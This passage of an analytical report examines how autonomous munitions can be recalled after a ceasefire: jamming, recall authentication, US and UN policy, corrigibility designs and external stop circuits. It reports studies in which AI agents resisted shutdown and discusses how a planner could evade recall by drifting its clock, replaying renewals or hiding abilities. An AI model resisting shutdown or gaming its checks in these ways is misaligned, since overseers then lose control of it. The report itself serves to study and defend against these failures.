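|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The link drops and the position becomes unreliable | May search and track | May search and track |
| 0:30 | Link and position come back | May attack | May search and track |
| 0:35 | Both fail again | May search and track, unless it has already dived | May search and track |
| 5:00 | The jamming ends | May attack | May search and track; the two minutes begin |
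| 5:40 | A recall order arrives | Too late if it has attacked | Turns for home |

Oktenli intends the delay to stop an enemy from manipulating the weapon, but it has a second use that he does not discuss. A recall that jamming had blocked can arrive after the link returns and before the weapon regains permission to attack. If the unit repeats the recall every 30 seconds and each attempt has an even chance of getting through, four attempts in two minutes give a 94 per cent chance that at least one arrives in time. The unit has to keep repeating the order, but a headquarters that believes its first message arrived may stop.

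Oktenli adds that a permission should lapse if the evidence behind it changes. Suppose the munition gains permission to attack by tracking one radar for two minutes, then loses that track and picks up another. The permission should not carry over to the new target. Testers should try to defeat the recovery rule with pulses of interference and plot what the weapon was allowed to do at each moment. The Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems already calls for electronic attack and degraded conditions in trials, he says, but no standard yet requires testers to record how a weapon's permissions change over time.

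The right delay varies. A gun defending a ship against a wave of missiles would be useless if it waited two minutes after every burst of noise, but a munition near a town can wait that long. Oktenli therefore wants regulations to specify the process for choosing the rule and let each programme set the length of the delay.

### The safe-zone objection

If a weapon stands down when jammed, the enemy can protect anything by putting a jammer next to it. Oktenli raises this objection himself and answers that the enemy will be jamming anyway. He adds that leaving a weapon with full authority on poor evidence does nothing to defeat the jamming and "converts uncertainty into permission". He also recommends designing a useful reduced mode before the mission. A jammed munition could keep navigating, tracking and passing on data, and could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard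 sensors agreed on what the target was.

This is a good answer when jamming has degraded the weapon's knowledge of its target, but in the ceasefire case it has not. The munition homes on the radar's own emissions and may identify the radar perfectly, but no onboard sensor can detect whether the order to attack still stands. Under the reduced mode that Oktenli describes, the munition might therefore still be allowed to attack, which would break the ceasefire.

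Even with more sensors, designers have to decide whether a weapon must be in contact with its operator to attack. Oktenli lists operator status among the things a permission might depend on, but does not say when it should. If contact is required, jamming protects the radar during the war as well as after it, but without that requirement a blocked recall won't stop the weapon.

The protection is limited, however. A jammer that transmits continuously reveals its own position, and the unit can attack it with weapons that need no link or that have a human aboard. A jammer that transmits in bursts is harder to deal with. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. He treats this as a reason for slow recovery, which prevents a burst from toggling the weapon's permission. But slow recovery also makes bursts more effective at keeping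 the weapon disarmed. Under the two-minute rule, a five-second burst every two minutes would keep it disarmed indefinitely, with the jammer transmitting about 4 per cent of the time.

Commanders could accept a safe zone in some places and not in others. They might require contact for an attack near a town, or for any attack in a week when governments are negotiating, but not for an attack on a warship far out at sea. They already vary rules of engagement similarly, and this leaves the decision to people who know how likely a recall is.

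### How strict the check on a recall should be

The number of genuine recalls that a stricter authentication check rejects depends on what makes it stricter. For example, attaching a longer code to each message makes the code harder to guess, but it also makes noise more likely to corrupt the message. The figures below assume that an order is 32 bits long before the code is added, that noise flips one bit in a hundred, that the munition discards any message with an error, and that a forger sends ten random guesses a second for six hours.

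| Code length | A genuine recall passes, one attempt | A genuine recall passes, ten attempts | A forger succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 32 bits | 53% | Over 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 128 bits | 20% | 89% | Practically never |

Here 32 bits is the best choice, and the trade-off looks mild. Real radios reduce it further by sending extra bits that let the receiver correct errors.

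The keys and clocks used to authenticate orders cause further problems. If the munition accepts only orders stamped within the last 30 seconds and its clock drifts by a minute, it will reject every genuine recall for the rest of the flight, however often the unit repeats it. If it accepts orders up to ten minutes old, an enemy can record a recall meant for one munition and replay it to others that share the key. Giving each munition its own key prevents this but leaves the unit with hundreds of keys to manage, and one clerical error will leave it unable to recall a munition. Requiring two officers to sign each recall guards against a traitor or a stolen key but makes recall impossible if either officer is dead.

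Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon lists both spoofing and jamming among the causes of weapon failure. But a programme focused mainly on preventing spoofing will tend to tighten the checks on orders, and those checks will then reject more of the genuine orders that get through the jamming.

Checking recalls less strictly than attack orders could ease the conflict. A forged order to attack could kill friendly troops, while a forged recall usually ends only one mission. If a forbidden strike does ten times as much harm as a valid strike does good, as assumed earlier, the munition should obey a doubtful recall whenever the chance that it is genuine exceeds one in eleven. But an enemy who discovers this will send many forged recalls, which lowers that chance, so the check on recalls must still be fairly strict.

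A compromise is for the munition to respond to a doubtful recall with a reversible action. It would stop attacking, circle, and request confirmation, then resume the attack if none came within a few minutes. A forger could waste its fuel but could not send it home. The Global Hawk's crash shows the danger of letting a weakly checked order trigger an irreversible stop, so irreversible actions such as self-destruction should require the strictest check, even when their purpose is safety.

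### Commander's intent

Armies have long prepared subordinates for losing contact by telling them the purpose of an operation as well as their task. Knowing this purpose, called the *commander's intent*, lets a lieutenant who has lost contact work out what the commander would want. For example, a lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross has a reason to leave once the last refugees are over.

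The Modern War Institute published an article in 2025 arguing that unmanned systems will need some version of this to continue useful missions after losing contact. Oktenli also cites a later analysis that would give machines coded boundaries, limits on target recognition, abort rules, and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or attacking. These are more limited than a human officer's understanding because they only provide instructions for situations that somebody thought of in advance.

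Such a list could have helped in the ceasefire case. If the unit wanted the radars destroyed only to protect its own aircraft, it could have programmed the munition to hold fire once no friendly aircraft had flown in the area for an hour. A ceasefire would probably ground the aircraft, so their absence would be an indirect sign of one. The same rule would also make the munition hold fire during bad weather, and an enemy could try to imitate whatever sign the rule used. A commander can reduce both risks by requiring several signs together, but the munition would then miss some real ceasefires.

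A planner that interpreted a broad statement of purpose could handle situations that nobody listed, but it could also more easily conclude that the purpose required it to keep attacking. For an order that never arrives, an explicit abort condition is easier to test, because engineers can simulate the condition and check that the munition stops.

### What American policy requires

The time and area rule in the US Department of Defense's current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), described earlier, lets a weapon that reaches its limits either break off its attack or request more input. A jammed weapon cannot request input, so it must break off. The rule is a form of expiry, but each programme chooses its own limits, so a six-hour grant would comply as well as a one-hour grant. The directive also excludes mines.

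The Department of Defense's 2012 rule on lost communications covered only semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not have applied to the munition in the ceasefire case. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 edition does not include this rule.

Other parts of the 2023 policy help indirectly. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off and must receive feedback on the system's status. Tests must pit the weapon against an adaptive enemy using realistic countermeasures, which should include jamming. The Department of Defense also commits to being able to deactivate AI systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". That phrase suits a malfunctioning weapon better than one under recall, because the jammed munition is still behaving as its designers and unit intended at launch.

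The White House announced the presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026, so its 90-day deadline for updating the directive falls in early September. The memorandum requires a review every year after that (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It also calls for military AI to be controllable and secure against unauthorised interference, two aims that conflict when a recall order is hard to authenticate.

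By early December, apparently no one had publicly reported that the update had appeared. It may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it quietly. Meanwhile, the department has continued to set up the organisation that will use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of October 2027 for initial operation of a new four-star command for drones and autonomous systems.

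According to Bloomberg, the April 2026 targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions while a human monitors, and contrasts this with current practice, in which a human starts them. For recall, that change matters more than the doctrine's better-known remarks about the speed of war. If a human has to start each attack, a broken link prevents it, but if the AI starts it and the human can only object, a broken link blocks the objection and the attack goes ahead. The change is therefore a move away from positive control, whether or not anyone at the Pentagon sees it that way.

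The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation cannot replace "human thinking or proactive communications". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, Bloomberg reports, does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the timing of attacks in their area, presumably including attacks by a weapon they have tried and failed to recall.

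### The UN talks

International rules are further off. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed this (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters). The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few objectors could weaken the text.

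Much of the argument was over wording. Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. Farge adds that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process outside the convention, where no single country could block a text, though the countries that make the most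 autonomous weapons might not take part.

The conference's president said the coming work would sort weapons into those that international law can prohibit and those it can regulate. Loitering munitions that attack radars would most likely be regulated, and the convention already has a model for regulating weapons that nobody can contact. Amended Protocol II sets a time by which mines must no longer be live and a maximum share that may fail, regardless of the cause of failure or the makers' intentions. An instrument on autonomous weapons could do the same by requiring, for example, that no more than one munition in a thousand can still attack an hour after losing contact. Inspectors could test this by cutting the link on a test range and checking whether the munition can still attack an hour later, although confirming so low a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 trials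 without a failure.

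## Remedies for systems that work against a recall

The resisting munition in the ceasefire case had already received its recall order, so a stronger transmitter or a relay aircraft would only have delivered the same order again. Remedies have to change what the planner gains by keeping the munition in the air, or limit what the munition can physically do once the order arrives.

### Changing what the planner gains

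Designers can try to make a planner indifferent to being stopped by compensating it for whatever it would lose. The compensation has to be exact, as *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people press a button to end petrol production, and the agent then loses 2 points for each further petrol car. It can also give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for a later press. If electric cars earn 2 points after the press, it doesn't lobby, and if they earn 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier press. Nobody could reliably guess the right figure in advance, so Holtman has the agent calculate its own compensation when people press the button.

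This is the design mentioned earlier that provably meets six corrigibility requirements. The proof assumes that nothing hostile in the agent's surroundings is strong enough to break the safety layer that makes this calculation, but an enemy on a battlefield may well be. Holtman also reports a later case in which an agent met every requirement and was still less corrigible than people would want.

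Indifference has another drawback when a munition can detect things its unit cannot. If a bus parks beside the radar, reporting it might prompt a recall, but an indifferent munition gains nothing by sending the report. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that a system not cause a stop request, on the ground that a system about to do catastrophic harm may be right to encourage one.

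A planner may instead defer because it is unsure what its operators want, as in the off-switch game, but this reason weakens with experience. In the earlier strike example, the planner estimated a 5 per cent chance that a strike would lose 10 points, so waiting for an answer gained it 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 points. Suppose the unit then approves a thousand similar strikes and the planner's estimate falls to 0.1 per cent. Waiting now gains only 0.01 points, and if the fuel and opportunities lost by waiting are worth 0.02 points, the planner will attack without asking. Yet a thousand routine approvals provide little evidence about a rare event such as a ceasefire.

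The most direct remedy is to train the planner to treat a valid recall as part of the mission, for example with the penalty for post-recall strikes described earlier. However, Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary score can make it always wrong to evade a shutdown, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. A 10-point penalty would deter a post-recall strike on a radar worth 1 point, but not on a command post that someone later values at 50. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore rank obedience above everything else and let the planner compare mission scores only among equally obedient actions. A planner that followed this rule literally would give up any amount of mission success to reduce its chance of disobedience very slightly, so it might refuse to fly out of range of its unit's transmitter.

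*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a goal so that a system accepts updates sent through designated channels. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid on which certain tiles, only some of them designated channels, may send it a shutdown signal unless it first presses a button that disables them. A munition built this way would have reason to accept a recall from its unit's transmitter but not from an enemy's, as the unit would want. It might also resist a genuine recall if headquarters had lost its own transmitter and sent the order through an undesignated one borrowed from a neighbouring brigade.

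In another experiment, the researchers gave language models a rewritten version of the goal of passing a set of tests. The models did not try to avoid being shut down for cheating on the tests. This is encouraging, but as in the Gemini test, the goal was stated in a prompt rather than acquired in training.

Perez describes a more unusual proposal by Vincent Conitzer, to build a system whose main goal is to be switched off and whose second goal is to do useful work. The system works while it is too weak to achieve its main goal, and shuts itself down if it ever becomes able to defeat its safeguards. The idea suits a computer in a laboratory better than a munition, which could achieve the main goal at any time by crashing.

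### A stop mechanism outside the planner

All of these methods depend on the planner having the motives its designers intended, but an external stop mechanism does not. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when a surrounding program executes it. For example, when a model is asked to send an email, it produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. That program is conventional software, so people can halt it by closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes.

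On a munition, the planner's output is a stream of commands to the rudder, engine and fuze. A command to arm the warhead does nothing until the fuze acts on it. Engineers could therefore put a separate stop circuit between the planner and those parts, with its own antenna, key, clock and battery. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The stop circuit receives the recall and checks the authentication code itself.
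2. It cuts a current to the fuze, and a spring then pushes the fuze's safety barrier into place.
3. It disconnects the planner from the rudder and hands over to a scripted autopilot that flies home.
4. If the munition cannot get home, the circuit cuts off the engine over open ground.

The order of these steps matters because cutting the engine first could drop a live warhead on a town. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators follow a set sequence because an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Many plants are also wired so that a loss of power moves the process towards a safe state, and the spring in the fuze likewise makes the warhead safe if power is lost.

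Perez argues that authentication, the check on the sender's authority and the means of carrying out the stop should be independent of the system being stopped. That system should not determine whether a valid order binds it. The munition's planner would therefore need to have no connection that would let it change the key, the clock or the fuze current.

Holtman thinks such separation is often easy for limited systems such as self-driving cars, as long as nothing under the system's control can damage the off switch or keep people from reaching it. It becomes hard when a system can build or take over new equipment, which Holtman thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do. A lone munition is more like the car because its parts are fixed. A munition that can send targets to other munitions can also act through them, so disarming its own warhead will not stop the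 others.

An enemy can also attack the stop circuit. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A stop circuit with few functions and no way to load new software over the radio would give an enemy fewer ways to attack it.

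### What an outside stop leaves unsolved

A stop circuit cannot act on a recall that a jammer has blocked, so the munition also needs an independent timer that disarms the warhead unless a signed renewal arrives. In the table, the timer is assumed to run for one hour after the last renewal.

| | The recall arrives | A jammer blocks the recall |
|---|---|---|
| The planner would obey | It turns for home | It may attack until the timer runs out |
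| The planner resists | The stop circuit disarms it | It may attack until the timer runs out |

Like the one-hour limits discussed earlier, the timer would save the radar in hour four of the ceasefire case, but not one found at two and a half hours. Perez describes similar proposals for AI chips that would run only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation, and notes that the value of these proposals depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

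A reliable stop can also make a planner attack sooner. Suppose a planner maximises its chance of destroying a radar. That chance is 50 per cent if it immediately attacks a poorly identified target and 60 per cent if it searches patiently and isn't recalled, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a recall during the search. If the planner can block nine recalls in ten, searching gives it a 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) chance, or about 58 per cent, so it searches. If an outside circuit enforces every recall, the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, and the planner attacks at once. Engineers who add such a circuit therefore still need to work on the planner's objective, or have separate hardware withhold permission to attack until the identification is good enough.

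People must also be willing to use the stop. *Human Control* calls a system *cautious* if, on average, shutting it down leaves people no worse off than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, a system could obey every stop order and still avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable. For example, a munition that also relayed missile warnings to a convoy would be hard to recall, because its unit might lose the warnings. A separate relay would solve this. *Human Control* proves that a system benefits its user, in expected value, if it is cautious, obeys every shutdown request and ensures that the user asks for shutdown whenever it is needed.

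### Recalls at costly moments

Testers should send recalls when obeying would set back the planner's objective most. For the munition, that might be just after it has identified its most valuable target, when it has destroyed one of two linked radars, or at the last point from which it can still pull out of a dive. The replay method of Biyani and colleagues would be easy to apply to recorded flights, since engineers could repeat one flight many times, sending the recall at a different point each time.

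When testers send a recall matters more than how many they send. Suppose a munition resists half of the recalls that arrive in the three and a half minutes before it dives, about 1 per cent of a six-hour flight, and obeys all others. If testers send 300 recalls at random times, there is a 22 per cent chance that they will see no resistance. If they send ten recalls inside that window, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

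Testers should also record what the munition does, whatever it replies, because a monitor that checks only for refusals can miss most failures. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, open postponements or refusals made up only 17 per cent of the failures on bug-fixing tasks and 29 per cent on command-line tasks. In most of the other failures, the agent issued its next task command.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, warned in comments on the UN negotiating text that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. This warning is sound for a munition that passes simulated tests, especially since Perez cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a secret password. But if a munition clearly interferes with a recall even once in simulation, that is enough reason to keep the design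 off the battlefield until engineers have explained why.

The stop circuit needs its own test that does not depend on the planner behaving naturally. Engineers can replace the planner with software written to defeat the circuit. If that software cannot keep the warhead armed after a recall, a learned planner with the same connections will probably have difficulty doing so too. Each test and each real flight should produce a log that the planner cannot edit. Perez notes that cutting a system's power may destroy the log, so the stop circuit should save and transmit the log entries before it cuts off anything.

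### Wording the mission and naming who may recall it

Commanders can carelessly word an order so that the mission outranks a recall. "Destroy the radars at all costs" and "do not return until the area is clear" both make no exception for one. A safer order is to attack radars in the marked area until 14:00 or until recalled, with a recall ending the mission and counting as success. Gemini complied every time when its instructions put shutdown first, which suggests that such wording can help a controller that understands language.

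Clear wording does not guarantee that a system will obey a recall. According to Perez, most models in Palisade's experiments became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over a user's. Perez concludes that the model treats an instruction as one more consideration to weigh, however firmly people phrase it. Good wording is therefore worth having mainly because it takes no effort and, if the munition carries on, rules out the innocent explanation that the order was unclear.

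The order should also name who may send a recall. *Meaningful human command* (2023) holds that any military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a legally recognised member of the armed forces, and proposes advance directives for periods when the commander and the machine are apart. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that in a coalition, an autonomous system may operate alongside allied systems, so an American observer could be the first to see that a British munition needs recalling. The directive should specify whether a recall from that observer is valid.

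People who are allowed to stop a machine do not always do so. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Making one named officer responsible for recalling the munition reduces the risk that everyone waits for someone else, but that officer may be asleep or out of contact.

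After a refinery fire in 2012, California began requiring oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. A military unit could adopt a similar compromise by letting any forward observer pause a munition's attack for a few minutes, but letting only a few named officers recall it.

Giving recall keys to more officers makes it more likely that one of them can be reached, but it also gives an enemy more keys to steal. If each officer is reachable 80 per cent of the time and each key has a 1 per cent chance of capture, going from one officer to three raises the chance of reaching somebody from 80 to about 99 per cent and the chance of a stolen key from 1 to about 3 per cent. Because a forged recall can do only limited harm, three officers look like the better choice.

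### Weapons that may refuse orders

Some writers want autonomous weapons to be able to disobey. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, examine whether a robot should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful. Soldiers are expected to refuse such orders, and a munition over the target may detect a bus that its unit cannot see. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for a Danish centre for war studies, notes that many people think refusal would help armies obey the law. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

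Holland Michel's own objection is that someone whom a machine prevents from breaking the law has not chosen to follow it, and that this erodes the human agency on which legal compliance depends. The objection is strongest when software interprets the law in the field. It is weaker when a commander has decided before launch that the munition must not attack near a bus, because the refusal then carries out the commander's own judgement.

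In practice, most refusals would be mistakes. Suppose one attack order in a thousand is unlawful, and the software refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones. Out of a thousand orders it would refuse about 21, and only one of those would be unlawful. Operators would therefore want a way to overrule it. Collins (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argues that people should have "the last word" in at least some situations, because machines are sometimes wrong. But an officer determined to give an unlawful order could use the same override.

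The debate about refusal mostly concerns orders to attack, and its conclusions do not carry over to orders to stop. Holland Michel defines refusal as rejecting or deviating from an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal. A munition that ignored the ceasefire recall because it ranked protecting friendly aircraft higher would fit this definition. Engineers who had given it a general power to refuse would have made this outranked update possible.

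If a munition wrongly refuses to attack, the unit loses an opportunity but can send another weapon, whereas a munition that wrongly refuses to stop may kill people the recall was meant to protect. A sensible rule would therefore let a weapon decline to begin or continue an attack, but never let it decline an authenticated order to stop.

This rule is hardest to apply when stopping is itself dangerous. An order to self-destruct might reach a munition above a village, or an order to stand down might reach an interceptor that is protecting a hospital. Designers can handle the first case by making the order to cease attacking always binding while letting the munition adjust where it comes down. The second case has no technical solution, because somebody has to judge whether the interceptor is still needed. That should be the officer who sends the order and is accountable for it.

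A refusal can also be hard to recognise. Collins remarks that a non-compliant machine is easy to build, because a machine that never responds to its users is non-compliant. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adds that a machine may disobey its user while doing exactly what its developers programmed. An investigator who hears that a munition "refused" a recall should therefore first ask which rule produced the refusal. If no rule did, the munition may have broken down or resisted.

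### How the remedies compare and conflict

In the table, "helps" means a remedy makes the failure less likely or limits its effects, and "partly" means it does so only under some conditions. "Worse" means it can make the failure more likely.

| Remedy | Missing update | Rejected update | Outranked update | Active resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays, better antennas, an added receiver, repeated orders | Helps | Partly | No effect | No effect |
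| Standing down when the link fails | Helps | No effect | No effect | Partly |
| After link loss, attacking only targets already chosen | Partly | No effect | No effect | Partly |
| Expiry on separate hardware | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Expiry in the planner's own software | Helps | Helps | Partly | No effect, or worse |
| Positive control, up to the control point | Helps | Helps | Partly | Only if separate hardware enforces it |
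| Slow recovery of permissions | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stricter authentication | No effect | Worse | No effect | No effect, or worse |
| A looser check on recalls, or a pause when one is doubtful | No effect | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed abort conditions | Partly | Partly | Partly | No effect |
| A broad statement of the commander's purpose | Partly | Partly | Worse | Worse |
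| Recall at the top of the priorities, and clear mission wording | No effect | No effect | Helps | Partly |
| Indifference to being stopped | Worse | No effect | Helps | Partly |
| Deference from uncertainty | No effect | No effect | Partly | Partly |
| Training that counts a recall as part of the mission | Partly | Worse if most training recalls are forged | Helps | Partly |
| A stop circuit outside the planner | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helps once the order arrives |
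| Recalls at costly moments in testing | No effect | Reveals it | Reveals it | May reveal it |
| Logs that the system cannot edit | Shows the cause | Shows the cause | Shows the cause | Shows the cause |
| Several named officers who may recall | Partly | Partly | No effect | No effect |
| A general power to refuse orders | No effect | No effect | Worse | Worse |

Expiry enforced by separate hardware is the only remedy that limits all four failures, because it works even if no message arrives and the planner doesn't comply. But it takes effect only after a delay, and it also ends valid missions.

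Persistence through jamming causes the sharpest conflict. A munition that carries on without a link will miss recalls, and if it has a planner, it also has a reason to seek out a jammed valley, just as it had a reason to switch off its radio. If it must stand down without a link, the planner gains nothing by entering the valley and does better to stay in contact. Standing down by default therefore protects against missed recalls and also discourages the munition from avoiding them, as long as the planner cannot override the default. The drawback is that every jammer creates a safe zone around itself, because munitions stand down there.

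Strict authentication keeps out forged recalls but rejects more genuine ones. Biyani and colleagues found the same trade-off in most of the models they tested on command-line tasks without a signature check. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro both failed to stop on fewer than 10 per cent of genuine requests and stopped by mistake on fewer than 20 per cent of planted ones. A signature check eases this trade-off, but if the planner performs a strict check itself, it can hide resistance by letting its clock drift, because the log will show only an ordinary authentication failure. Keeping the key and the clock in a separate circuit prevents this, although real faults will still cause rejections.

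Expiry has the same weakness when the planner's own software runs it. Suppose two more hours in the air would raise the chance of destroying a radar from 60 to 70 per cent. The planner would then gain 0.1 points by setting the clock back two hours or replaying an old renewal. The unit may stop repeating its recall because it believes the munition's authority has lapsed. For a scripted munition, a timer in the main software is adequate apart from ordinary faults, since the controller has no objective that changing the time would serve. If the controller can plan, the timer needs its own clock, key, battery and connection to the fuze.
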